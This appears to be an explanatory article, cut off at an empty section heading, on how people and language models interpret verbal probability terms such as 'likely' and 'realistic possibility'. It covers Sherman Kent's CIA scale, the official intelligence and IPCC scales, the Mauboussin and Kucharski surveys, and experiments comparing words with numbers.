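# Verbal probability terms: the Mauboussin survey and the case for numbers

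## Sherman Kent and the first attempts to define probability words

A verbal probability term is a word or phrase that expresses a chance without a number, such as "likely", "a real possibility" or "might happen". These terms are common in forecasts, medical advice and government reports, but two people can take the same term to mean very different chances. Andrew and Michael Mauboussin measured these differences in a survey of the public, published in 2018. Their survey extended work that began at the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) with a misunderstanding over two words in a paper about Yugoslavia.

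In March 1951 the American intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint judgement for senior policymakers, on whether the Soviet Union or its satellites would invade Yugoslavia that year. The drafters could not tell what the Kremlin would decide, but they pointed to military and propaganda preparations in the satellite states and concluded that an attack "should be considered a serious possibility". About twenty specialists worked on the draft, the CIA's Board of National Estimates oversaw the near-final text, and an interagency committee under the Director of Central Intelligence approved it.

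Sherman Kent, who sat on the Board, recounted what followed in *Words of Estimative Probability* (Kent, 1964), published thirteen years later in the CIA's in-house journal. A few days after the estimate appeared, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the writers had had in mind. Kent said his own figure was about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the chairman, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other Board members the same question. Each had had a somewhat different figure in mind, from about 20 to 80 at the low end to 80 to 20 at the high end.

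So one member had approved the sentence thinking the chance of war was 20 percent, and another thinking it was 80 percent. Kent wrote that this shook him more than the State Department's misreading did. The Yugoslavia paper was the office's twenty-ninth estimate, and he wondered whether the Board had spent five months only seeming to agree on its judgements.

Kent's account is weak evidence. He was writing from memory about a board that began with eight members, and he gave only his own figure and the two extremes. People asked afterward what odds they had in mind may also make up a number on the spot, in which case the Board's agreement meant even less. Later surveys on the same question, including one of NATO officers, had more respondents and better conditions.

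A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a number from 0 to 100%. Kent's credence in an attack was 65%, but readers could not learn that figure, or anyone else's, from the approved phrase "serious possibility". Calibration is how closely stated chances match how often the events happen. A forecaster who gives 70% to each of a hundred events is well calibrated at that level if about seventy of them happen. Nobody can check the calibration of "serious possibility". When no invasion came in 1951, the member at 20% and the member at 80% could both have said that the estimate was consistent with that outcome. Even if the estimate had used numbers, one event would not have shown whether the forecasters were well calibrated, but a few dozen estimates might have begun to show it.

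### Kent's scale

Kent and Max Foster, a lawyer on the Board, set out to fix the vocabulary of verbal probability terms in intelligence estimates, which Kent called "words of estimative probability". Their first rule concerned the word "possible". Kent wanted to keep it for important things that might happen but for which there was no evidence on which to set odds. In a ten-horse race, he wrote, it is possible that any of the horses will win, even the one with three legs. Writers were never to modify the word, because an adjective such as "serious", "distinct" or "good" hints at a probability without committing the writer to one. Kent conceded that in ordinary speech "possible" also means a low chance, something under 40 or 30 or 20%. He thought this made "serious possibility" worse, because the reader then has to guess how far the adjective raises that low chance.

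The two men drew up a chart for events where the evidence permitted odds. Their first version began with eleven phrases and attached odds to each. Kent soon thought this foolish because intelligence data could not support such fine distinctions and readers would not pick up so much precision from words. The second version began with the numbers and had five steps.

| Term | Central value | Margin | Resulting range |
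|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | give or take about 6 | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75% | give or take about 12 | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | give or take about 10 | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30% | give or take about 10 | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | give or take about 5 | 2–12% |

The scale put certainty at 100% and impossibility at 0%. The ranges for the terms in between left small gaps, so no term fits a chance of 15%, 61% or 62%. In a note to readers, Kent explained "unlikely", which he counted as a synonym of "probably not", as a chance of about 25%. The chart he designed gives 30% for "probably not", though 25% is well within its margin.

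Kent's terms had many synonyms. "Likely", "we believe" and "we estimate" all counted as "probable", "highly likely" counted as "almost certain", and "could", "might" and "perhaps" counted as "possible". In a footnote, Kent considered what happens when writers combine these terms. If "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75%, then "we believe it likely" ought to mean 75% of 75%, or about 56%. Writers don't intend that. They add "we believe" out of modesty, and Kent would have ruled that only "likely" expresses the odds. Another problem was that a 30% chance of something grave matters a great deal, but a writer who follows the chart and calls it "improbable" will seem to dismiss it. Kent had less to offer here, and advised writers to use more words.

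### Poets and mathematicians

Kent called his opponents "poets" and his own side "mathematicians", and he admitted that he meant "poets" as a mild rebuke. He thought they were defeatist about how much a writer can communicate. One of them replied that Kent was not a mathematician but more like a sociologist who uses artificial definitions to give language "a bogus precision".

An example from Kent shows their disagreement most clearly. Suppose an analyst writes that Khrushchev "may well" have had some plan in mind. The analyst lacks the evidence to write "probably" but believes the idea is more than idle speculation, which "may" alone would not convey. The poets wanted to keep "may well" for such cases. Kent called it fudging, a way to suggest odds without stating them, and the poets invited him to write something without fudging.

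The poets' better argument was that there are probably as many poets among readers as among writers, and that such a reader will take only a general impression from "probable", however carefully the writer chose it. Kent granted the point, but wrote, "I am not reconciled; I deplore it". Only experiments on whether readers follow an official scale can test this argument, because a chart on the writer's wall doesn't show how people read.

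The mathematicians did not agree with one another either. Attachés graded their reports on a numbered scale where "possibly true" was in the middle, as if it meant even odds. Photo interpreters used "possible" roughly where Kent used "probable", and "probable" where he used "almost certain". Each group had defined its terms carefully, but a reader who applied one group's definitions to another's reports would have misread them.

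A few copies of Kent's chart went up on office walls, and some colleagues wanted it printed inside the back cover of every estimate. Others laughed at it or never looked at it. Foster, Kent's one firm ally, left early, and Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary. He settled for pestering colleagues, which won him some converts. He had also come to think a printed glossary impractical. Allowing only five phrases would have severely restricted the prose, while a chart with every accepted synonym would have been too big for the page and needed constant revision. Someone would also have had to tell the Director of Central Intelligence that a phrase he had just scribbled down was not allowed.

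Kent's efforts to quantify such judgements had some success elsewhere in the government, although CIA editors wrote in a later preface to the essay that they "did not prevail". *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) describes how the idea fared at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's counterpart to the CIA. General Daniel Graham, who had worked under Kent, had the DIA print Kent's table inside the cover of its estimates. In January 1976 the agency also began putting percentages into some of its reports, along with a letter from A to C for the analyst's confidence in the sources. It then asked 750 readers for their views. Most of the 128 who replied favoured the percentages, but there was little enthusiasm for the letters.

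Only about one reader in six answered the survey, so it is weak evidence of what intelligence consumers in general wanted. Marchio also cites a 1977 study, based on interviews with 97 producers and consumers of intelligence, that found little concern about the usual wording, even though interviewees admitted that "probably" did not mean the same thing to everyone. The DIA kept its percentages until at least August 1977. Marchio found no definitive account of why they disappeared, but he attributes it in large part to the departure of the officials who had pushed for them. Some analysts had also objected, like the poets, that a percentage made a hunch look more exact than it was.

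### The scales in use now

An official probability scale is an organisation's table that assigns a numerical range to each approved term. The American intelligence agencies adopted one in 2015, half a century after Kent's essay. From 2005 their estimates had carried a text box that arranged the terms in order along a line, but without numbers. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, added the numbers in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). Marchio, writing while the directive was under revision, described the proposed table as an adaptation of Kent's. Later amendments concern training and the handling of complaints. The current table has seven steps with two alternative names for each, so "likely" and "probable" both mean 55 to 80%.

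Britain's scale is older. Defence Intelligence developed the original in the early 2000s, and all of British intelligence assessment now uses an updated form, according to its *Communicating probability* (2023). The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives the current version, in which "likely or probable" means about 55 to 75%. Defence Intelligence left gaps between the steps because it thought a continuous scale would give a false impression of accuracy. The UK government uses words instead of numbers for a similar reason. Most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and readers might take "55%" as more precise than it is. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) also expects analysts to explain any probability wording that is not on the scale.

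Kent would have banned the British term "realistic possibility" because it modifies "possibility", as did the phrase that caused the trouble in 1951. The British instead defined it as about 40% to just under 50%. Oddly, their yardstick has no term for an exactly even chance.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, instead uses a scale with nested ranges. In *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) defined "likely" as 66 to 100% and "very likely" as 90 to 100%, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". They told report authors to choose the most informative wording, so "likely" on its own usually suggests that the report authors were not prepared to go as high as 90%, though the definition allows for higher probabilities. Mastrandrea and colleagues also called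 the boundaries "fuzzy". Where there is enough information, they preferred a range such as 90–95% to a verbal term, which puts them closer to Kent's mathematicians than either intelligence service is.

Allan, Arias and colleagues, in *Summary for Policymakers*, kept the same scale for the panel's Sixth Assessment in 2021. Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both*, noted that the wider framework had not changed since 2010, despite criticism that authors applied it inconsistently. The Sixth is still the latest complete assessment, and the IPCC (2026) invited experts to review the first draft of the Seventh's physical-science volume between August and October 2026.

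| US intelligence, ODNI | UK government (approximate) | IPCC, Mastrandrea and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance / remote: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0 to 5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |
| Very unlikely / highly improbable: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Unlikely / improbable: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance / roughly even odds: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40 to under 50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
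| Likely / probable: 55–80% | Likely or probable: 55–75% | Likely: 66–100% |
| Very likely / highly probable: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Almost certain / nearly certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95 to under 100% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |

All three bodies distinguish these terms from analytic confidence, which is how sound the basis for a probability is. An analyst can give a 50% chance to heads in a coin toss and to a candidate winning an obscure election, but have a far better basis for the coin toss. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, in case readers confuse them. The UK government has analysts rate their confidence high, moderate or low after considering the information, the rigour of the analysis and how fast the situation is changing. The IPCC has five levels of confidence, and Mastrandrea and colleagues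 warned against reading any of them as a probability. Kent's chart had no separate scale for confidence, but his unmodified "possible" partly served that purpose by marking cases where the evidence did not support giving any odds.

If Kent's "probable" (63 to 87%) is treated as his "likely", the four scales' ranges for "likely" overlap only between 66 and 75%. An event with a 58% chance is "likely" to an American or British analyst, "about as likely as not" to an IPCC author, and "chances about even" on Kent's chart. At 85%, an IPCC author can write "likely" and Kent could have written "probable", but an American analyst would write "very likely" and a British analyst "highly likely".

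## What the Mauboussin survey and similar surveys found

The official scales define "likely" for trained writers, but most readers have never seen one and go by their own sense of the word. Andrew Mauboussin, a data scientist at Twitter, and his father Michael, research director at the investment firm BlueMountain Capital Management, ran an online survey to measure how people interpret such terms. They published the results in the *Harvard Business Review* in July 2018. The survey was open to anyone. Quartz, which used the answers to build a tool that turns a percentage into the nearest term, counted close to 2,000 respondents.

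Respondents read a word or phrase, imagined an event described that way, and estimated the percentage of the time it would happen. *How likely is "likely"?* (Collins, 2018) summarised the answers of 1,700 people as 90% ranges, which exclude the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of answers. The range was 55 to 90% for "likely", 20 to 80% for "real possibility", and 90 to 100% even for "always". Women tended to assign phrases higher probabilities than men did.

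Members of Kent's Board had disagreed just as widely about what probability "serious possibility" meant. The exact match is partly luck, but one unusual committee can't explain a spread among 1,700 people.

Disagreement over a term changes decisions only when the break-even chance falls inside the range of readings. Suppose a flood would cost a shopkeeper $10,000 and a barrier that would prevent the damage costs $4,000. A shopkeeper who goes by expected cost will buy the barrier if the chance of a flood is above 40%. If the forecast calls a flood a "real possibility", a shopkeeper who takes this to mean 25% expects to lose $2,500 and doesn't buy the barrier, while one who takes it to mean 75% expects to lose $7,500 and does. Both readings are well inside the survey's range. If the forecast were "likely" instead, about 95% of the respondents would buy the barrier, because only about one in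 twenty put "likely" below 55%. But if the barrier cost $7,000, the break-even chance would be 70%, and the respondents would be divided over "likely" too.

Michael Mauboussin has kept using the survey in his investment research. *Confidence* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2023) gave the range for "real possibility" as 25 to 85%, which is 5 points higher at each end than in 2018. The shift probably doesn't mean much, because most people answer such questions in fives and tens, so the ends of a range tend to move 5 points at a time. *Probabilities and Payoffs* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2025) reported answers from more than 3,000 people, who saw the terms in random order. The range for "might happen" was 10 to 70%. Mauboussin and Callahan singled out the words related to "possible" as especially troublesome.

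Annie Duke, a former professional poker player who advises companies on decisions, turned the survey into an exercise in chapter 5 of *How to Decide* (2020). Readers take the survey and keep their answers as a personal conversion table. A reader who can't name a percentage starts with the term that comes to mind, looks up the number they gave it, and adds a lower and an upper bound. The survey should be associated with this book, not with Duke's earlier *Thinking in Bets*, which was out by March 2018, before the Mauboussins' article. In an interview about the newer book, strategy+business' *Stop trusting your gut* (2021), Duke gave the 20 to 80% range for "serious possibility", where Collins has "real possibility". Duke may have confused the two because "serious possibility" was the phrase in Kent's story.

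A personal table like this helps people pin down their own credences. It does nothing for their readers, who have different tables.

### Terms that people agree on

Decades earlier, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reported replies to much the same question from 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers at the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. The analysts rated 41 expressions from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, and could mark any expression as unsuited to a number. Wark counted a consensus when at least 70% of respondents were within 10 points of the most common answer.

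"Probably" passed, with 90% of analysts within 10 points of 75%, and so did "likely", with 83% within 10 points of 70%. "Possibly" failed with 53%, as did "serious possibility", with only 49% of analysts near the most frequent answer of 60%. Answers for "serious possibility" had two peaks, and Wark put its significant range at 25 to 95%. So the phrase that embarrassed Kent's Board was one of the worst available, and "probably" would have caused much less trouble.

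The policy officers generally gave lower figures than the analysts, just as the State Department's chairman had read Kent's estimate lower than Kent did. But their most frequent answer for "serious possibility" was 70%, higher than the analysts'. Only one of the 303 people who replied thought that no number suited any of the expressions. Wark took this as a sign that nearly everyone in intelligence accepted numerical readings, but conceded that people who disliked such readings had probably not bothered to reply.

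The best-known chart on the subject comes from a much smaller survey. More than a decade after Kent's essay, Scott Barclay and colleagues published a handbook on decision analysis for the US Department of Defense. It included the answers of 23 NATO officers who had read sentences about a Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia that differed only in the probability term. Barclay remarked that the officers were clearly not using Kent's scale, though they knew it. This is early evidence for Kent's "poets", who doubted that readers would follow such definitions, but 23 officers are too few to settle the question.

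The chart showed Kent's ranges together with the officers' answers, which is probably why people often credit the survey to him. *Perception of Probability Words* gives this history and reports a 2019 survey that asked 123 people, mostly undergraduates, about the same terms. FlowingData's *how people interpret probability through words* (2018) attributed what appears to be the same chart to an internal CIA survey from the early 1990s.

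Kucharski, in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* (2026), released the answers from by far the largest of these surveys, an online quiz on 19 phrases that over 5,000 people took. The largest open dataset he had found before that covered just over a hundred people. Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, tabulated the numbers that 5,174 participants gave. The table below shows the range of answers for eight of the phrases after dropping the lowest and highest tenth. These ranges cover the middle 80% of answers, so they are somewhat narrower than 90% ranges.

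| Phrase | Median answer | Middle 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 20% | 5–30% |
| Might happen | 40% | 15–60% |
| About even | 50% | 50–50% |
| Realistic possibility | 60% | 25–80% |
| Likely | 75% | 60–85% |
| Probable | 75% | 60–85% |
| Highly likely | 90% | 75–95% |
| Almost certain | 95% | 90–99% |

Answers for "realistic possibility" varied the most of the 19 terms. Their standard deviation, a measure of how far answers typically lie from the average, was 20.5 points, about twice the 10.3 for "likely". The British government's official scale defines the phrase as 40 to just under 50%, but the median answer was 60%, so at least half of the participants placed it well above that range. British residents were the largest national group in the quiz, with 2,018 participants.

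Other distinctions that writers may care about did not affect the numbers people gave. "Likely" and "probable" had the same median and span. "Could happen", "may happen" and "might happen" all had a median of 40%, and when Kucharski asked people whether "could" or "might" conveyed the higher probability, they split almost evenly.

Kucharski did not ask respondents their sex, so his data can't show whether men and women differ as they did in the Mauboussins' survey. The differences he found between groups were tiny. Americans gave estimates about 1.03 times as high as Britons did for the same phrase, which turns 70% into 72%.

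### Stable averages

In *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, Mosteller and Youtz (1990) combined 20 studies of 52 expressions. The respondents were mostly students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. Although researchers asked their questions in different ways, the average probability people assigned to most expressions varied only modestly between studies. "Possible" was an exception because it meant distinctly different things to different people.

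Mosteller and Youtz found that adding a modifier such as "very" roughly halves a term's distance to the end of the scale. If "likely" means 70%, which is 30 points short of certainty, "very likely" should mean 85%, which is 15 points short. The rule holds up well in Kucharski's data, which came 36 years later. The average for "likely" there was 72.6%, so the rule predicts 86.3% for "highly likely", and the actual average was 85.3%.

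Professional background also seems to matter little. In *How Medical Professionals Evaluate Expressions of Probability*, Kong, Barnett and Mosteller asked people on a national medical computer network what probability each of 12 expressions conveyed when used to describe a symptom. Physicians, medical students and other professionals gave almost the same medians. The expressions ranked in the same order as in an earlier study, but their values differed.

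The most recent synthesis is less reassuring about the exact values. *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* (Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2022) pooled 21 articles covering 35 expressions, with data from 1967 to 2018. For 29 of the 35, the studies differed by more than chance would explain. Some of the pooled averages are also strange, such as about 7% for "impossible", compared with 1% in Mosteller and Youtz. Many of the studies were small, with a median of 70 participants, and they mixed medical questions with questions that had no context. The order of the terms is therefore more reliable than any particular number. For a common term such as "likely", an average between 70 and 75% is a fair guide, and it fits the results from Wark's analysts, the 2019 survey and Kucharski's participants.

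An average near 70% doesn't help much when writing for one reader, who may take the term to mean 55% or 90%. Vogel and colleagues cite earlier research in which each person used probability terms consistently but different people had different vocabularies. They also cite a study in which British, Greek and Malaysian participants ranked 23 expressions in much the same order but gave them considerably different numbers.

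Negative terms can also mislead. If rain is "unlikely", dry weather should logically be "likely", and the two chances should add up to 100%. In Kucharski's data, the averages for the two words add up to only about 92%. A forecaster who calls rain "unlikely" conveys about a 19% chance of rain, while one who calls dry weather "likely" conveys about a 27% chance. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz found the same pattern in their 1989 paper, *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, where most positive terms were closer to 50% than their negatives were.

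### How much of the spread is disagreement

Survey answers can vary widely even when people understand a phrase the same way. Almost all of these surveys required a single number from each respondent, but Dhami (2018) notes that one person's reading of a phrase is itself broad or fuzzy. If two people both think "likely" covers anything from 60 to 85%, one might answer 65% and the other 80%, and the survey would record a 15-point gap between them even though they agree completely.

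Reagan and colleagues tested whether the form of the question affects the answers. They asked people for the single best number for each term, then for the range of acceptable numbers, and then for the terms that suited a given percentage. The results were highly consistent across the three methods, which supports the averages. But requiring a single number could still exaggerate how much people disagree.

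Mosteller and Youtz surveyed American and Canadian science writers in a study archived as *Numerical Meanings of Probabilistic Expressions* (2006). For each expression, they asked the writers for their own figure and for the lowest and highest figures they thought readers would give.

People also contradict themselves. According to Kucharski's *CAPphrase* page, which describes his quiz's method, each participant compared ten pairs of phrases, one of which repeated an earlier pair in reverse order. Some participants changed their answer about which phrase was more probable when they saw the pair again. Others chose one phrase as more probable but later gave it the lower number. A few misread the question. Kucharski mentions people who may have read "highly unlikely" as "highly likely", and his analysis drops answers more than four standard deviations from a phrase's average to reduce the effect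 of such errors.

Rounding also adds slightly to the spread. In Kucharski's quiz, more than half of the answers were multiples of ten, almost a third ended in five, and one participant in five rounded every answer. In the 2019 survey, 86% of answers ended in 0 or 5. Rounding to the nearest ten moves an answer by at most 5 points, so it cannot explain the 55-point gap between the low and high readings of "realistic possibility". Rounding matters more near the ends of the scale, where a probability of 5% is five times as large as one of 1%.

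The best reason to think most of the disagreement is real is that the same people, using the same method, agreed closely on other phrases. At least 80% of Kucharski's participants put "about even" at exactly 50%, where careless volunteers would have given scattered answers. Requiring a single number is a more serious problem, because it distorts answers more when a phrase is vague. Some of the spread for "realistic possibility" may therefore come from people who each had a wide range in mind. Even then, the phrase would have failed to tell readers how likely the event is.

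All of these samples consist of people who chose to answer. Most of the participants in Kucharski's quiz who gave their details were native English speakers, and Thimons describes the group as highly educated. Mosteller and Youtz approached 637 science writers, and 37% replied. About half of the studies that Vogel and colleagues pooled used student samples. People who enjoy a quiz about probability may be more careful with these terms than the public is. If so, the public disagrees more about what the terms mean, but none of these surveys drew a random sample that could show this. Most of the surveys also presented the phrases without context, and context can change how people read them.

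### Language models

People now get many of their probability terms from AI systems. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) gave a similar survey to 19 language models, ranging from small open ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They asked each model ten times to give a whole number from 0 to 100 for each of 11 terms, and compared the answers with the human averages from Mosteller and Youtz.

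On average, the models ranked the terms in the same order as people did and gave almost identical answers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest gap was at "possible", where the models averaged about 51% and people about 37%. Few people may mean 37%, though, because according to Petridis and colleagues, human answers to "possible" split between a group near zero and a group near 50%. The models' average is close to the second group's answers.

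Petridis and colleagues acknowledge that the human figures are old and that usage may have changed since. Kucharski's results make that explanation less likely. He did not test "possible", but in 2026 his participants still put "could happen", "may happen" and "might happen" at an average of 40 to 42%.

Apart from the three fixed points, the models tended to give both positive and negative terms higher numbers than people did. The gap was perhaps 2 points larger for "unlikely" and "improbable" than for "likely" and "probable", though the evidence for that difference is weak. If a medical assistant built on such a model calls a side effect "unlikely", the patient may infer a lower probability than the model would give if asked for a number. The experiment used only isolated terms and one wording of the instructions.

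Asking the models to explain their answers made most of them more consistent across trials, but it didn't bring their answers closer to people's or to one another's. It also produced some odd mistakes. In at least one trial, a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, reversed the scale and gave "impossible" a 90% chance.

Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model used probability terms consistently. They gave it a random number from 0 to 100, asked for a term that described that chance, and then asked in a separate query what number the term meant. The second number differed from the first by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. Always answering 50 would give an average error of 25 points. Four of the smaller models had larger average errors than that, and the answers of one, Mistral-7B, were statistically indistinguishable from random guessing. If a model like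 that describes a chance as "unlikely", asking it what number the term means would not recover the original number.

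## Experiments that compare words with numbers

Kent's opponents doubted that readers would follow an official probability scale even if they had one. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested this on 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian. Each participant read eight sentences from US intelligence reports, including a forecast that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" keep getting worse. They then gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability the writers had in mind.

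One group saw only the words. A second group could click a link to the American intelligence agencies' scale, and a third could see a term's range by moving the mouse over it. The fourth group read the range in brackets after the term, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)".

To measure agreement, Wintle and colleagues divided the overlap between a participant's range and the official range by the total span of the two. If a participant takes "very unlikely" to mean 1 to 15%, that range shares 10 points with the official range of 5 to 20%. Together the two ranges span 19 points, so the agreement is about 53%.

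| What participants saw | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to the scale | 39% | 64% |
| Range on mouse-over | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The link had little effect because people rarely used it. Only 47% of the group given the link ever clicked it, and those who did looked at the scale for two of the eight sentences on average. The brackets worked much better, but they put the answer in the question. It is more surprising that 18% of that group's best estimates still fell outside the range.

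Readers often misinterpret the IPCC's probability terms. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report. Among people who saw only words, with or without access to the scale, 53% of best estimates fell outside the official ranges. Printing a range beside each term reduced this to 41%. A quarter of the participants took "very likely", which officially means more than 90%, to mean less than 70%.

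Without the printed ranges, "unlikely" and "very unlikely" had the same median, 33%. With them, the medians fell to 24% and 17%. The wording of the sentences may partly explain these results. Budescu and colleagues had reworded some of them to get enough negative terms, and three of the six ended up with double negatives, such as "unlikely that there has not been significant anthropogenic warming". Some readers probably lost track of which outcome they were rating.

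*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014), a much larger study in 24 countries and 17 languages, found the same main result. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) reports that the study drew almost 11,000 valid responses and that people in every sample read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical ranges with the terms brought people's answers closer to the IPCC's scale and made them more alike across languages.

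N. H. Ravindranath, an IPCC author quoted by Verma, Howgego and Padma on the news site SciDev.Net, saw no reason to change. He argued that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the terms and that none had seriously objected. But people who misread a word don't usually know it, so a lack of objections is weak evidence that they understood.

Another option is to fit the scale to its readers. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, asked 34 Canadian intelligence analysts how well each probability from 0 to 100%, in steps of ten, fitted each term. They averaged the ratings to get a curve for each term and set the boundary between neighbouring terms where their curves crossed. They then tested the new scale on 27 British analysts. On average, 79% of the British analysts' readings fell inside its ranges,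 compared with 53% for the American scale and 56% for the British one.

A similar method raised agreement on four of the IPCC's terms from about 25% of readings to between 40 and 50%. But it produced a range of 40 to 75% for "likely", and a forecaster can't sensibly call an event with a 42% chance "likely", because it probably won't happen. How readers interpret a term can show that its official range is badly off, as with the IPCC's "very likely", but it can't be used to set every boundary.

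### Numbers without words

These remedies all keep the word, but another experiment, with about 1,200 adults in Canada and the United States, tested leaving it out. Participants saw NATO's scale, which defines "unlikely" as 10 to 40% and "likely" as 60 to 90%. They then read an intelligence forecast about whether half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive, or in some versions die. The forecast gave the chance as a word, a word with its range, or the range alone.

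The range alone produced as much agreement with the scale as the word and range together, and both produced clearly more than the word alone. People who got only the word had seen the scale moments before, yet their median answers for "likely" and "unlikely" were both close to 50%. About 11% of this group answered 50% with no margin on either side, compared with 0.3% of each other group. This 11% may not have been able to turn the word into a number.

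The forecast's wording may have made this worse, since it mentioned "half of these civilians", which could lead a careless reader to answer 50%. Without the people who answered 50%, the medians for both words fell inside NATO's ranges. Agreement was still lower with words alone, so this confusion explains only part of the difference.

Adding a word to a number can make people's estimates of risk less accurate. Knapp, Gardner and Woolf described the risks of a cancer treatment either with a word and a number, such as "common" with "up to 1 in 10", or with the number alone. People overestimated the risk in both cases, but by far more when the word was included.

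### Do numbers mislead decision makers?

Critics fear that percentages make a guess look too exact. If they do, officials may act on it too readily. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested this in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* on 407 national security officials at two American military colleges, most of them senior officers, and on 3,017 people online.

In the first experiment, participants read about proposed actions such as a raid to free hostages in Syria. Some saw the chances in words and others in percentages. They rated their support for the action, and for waiting to gather more information, on seven-point scales.

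In the main group of 208 officials, percentages lowered support by an average of 0.1 points, a difference that could easily be chance. The other 199 officials read only one version of the raid. Their support for the raid averaged 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, while support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. Online participants also became more cautious with numbers. None of the scenarios showed the consistent increase in support that the critics feared.

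The way Friedman and colleagues converted words to numbers complicates this result. They divided the probability scale into seven equal steps and gave each term the midpoint of its step. "Likely" became 65%, but most people read it as 70 to 75%. "Unlikely" became 35%, but the median reading in Kucharski's quiz was 20%. The percentages therefore probably made the raid look worse than the words did, with a lower chance of finding the hostages and a higher chance of harming civilians. That could explain why officials who got percentages were more cautious, and it could also have hidden a small tendency for percentages to make officials more willing to act. The experiment is decent evidence that percentages don't make officials much more reckless, but weak evidence that percentages make them careful.

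The second experiment favours the critics. Participants estimated the chances for 35 questions, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, using either percentages or seven verbal terms. Friedman and colleagues graded the answers with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower scores are better. Someone who gives 70% to a statement that turns out false scores 0.49, while an answer of 95% scores about 0.90.

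Officials who used percentages scored 14% worse on average than those who used words, and the gap online was 11%. The officials who used percentages also gave more extreme answers, averaging 26 percentage points from 50%, compared with 19 for those who used words. A person who feels nearly sure may write "95%" but choose "very likely" from a list, and "very likely" hurts their score less if they are wrong.

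The size of the gap depends on the number used to score each word. With the average meanings from Mosteller and Youtz, the gap shrinks to 6% for the officials. The worst forecasters accounted for most of it. Among participants who scored better than the median, those who used numbers did about as well as those who used words. Friedman and colleagues think training could correct the overconfidence, but they did not test that here. Without training, weak forecasters may do better with a short list of words.

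Wintle and colleagues describe a trial that Alan Barnes ran in his Canadian intelligence unit from 2004 to 2011, in which analysts put a figure out of ten beside each term, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Some objected at first that this made their judgements look scientific. Barnes reported that they came to accept the figures and that the figures drew more attention to the judgements. He was promoting the idea, so his account is not an independent test.

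### What words do that numbers don't

A verbal term can draw attention to the chance that something will happen or to the chance that it won't, and so imply advice as well as a probability. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which people gave the same probability to "some possibility" that a treatment would help and "quite uncertain" that it would, but almost three times as many endorsed the treatment when they read "some possibility".

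Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that words convey an implied recommendation more clearly than numbers do, but convey the probability itself less clearly. Words therefore help a speaker who wants to give advice, and a patient told only "60%" may not know what to do. But a doctor can give the number and then say what they would choose, which lets the patient question the advice separately from the odds. Intelligence analysts have more reason to avoid words that imply a recommendation, because they are supposed to leave policy to others.

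The direction of a verbal term also affects how credible a forecaster looks afterwards. Collins and Mandel found that when forecasters gave an event a low chance, those who used numbers had more credibility if it happened, and those who used words had more if it didn't. This is probably because "unlikely" sounds like a prediction that the event won't happen, so people credit or blame the forecaster accordingly. For high-probability forecasts, the format made no difference.

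Brun and Teigen in 1988, and Erev and Cohen in 1990, found that people on average prefer to give probabilities in words but to receive them in numbers. Words come more easily, don't commit speakers to precision they lack, and are harder to prove wrong. The first two are fair reasons to use words in conversation. But in a written report with many readers, a writer who takes a few minutes to choose numbers can save each reader from guessing what the words mean.

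Numbers may fail to capture what people feel about a risk. The psychologist Windschitl points out that a smoker can report a 45% chance of dying from lung cancer as a belief separate from the gut feeling that affects whether they smoke. A researcher trying to predict behaviour may therefore learn more from a question answered in words. This is a good reason to use words when measuring someone's feelings about a risk, but not when telling a listener how large the risk is.

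### How context changes the meaning

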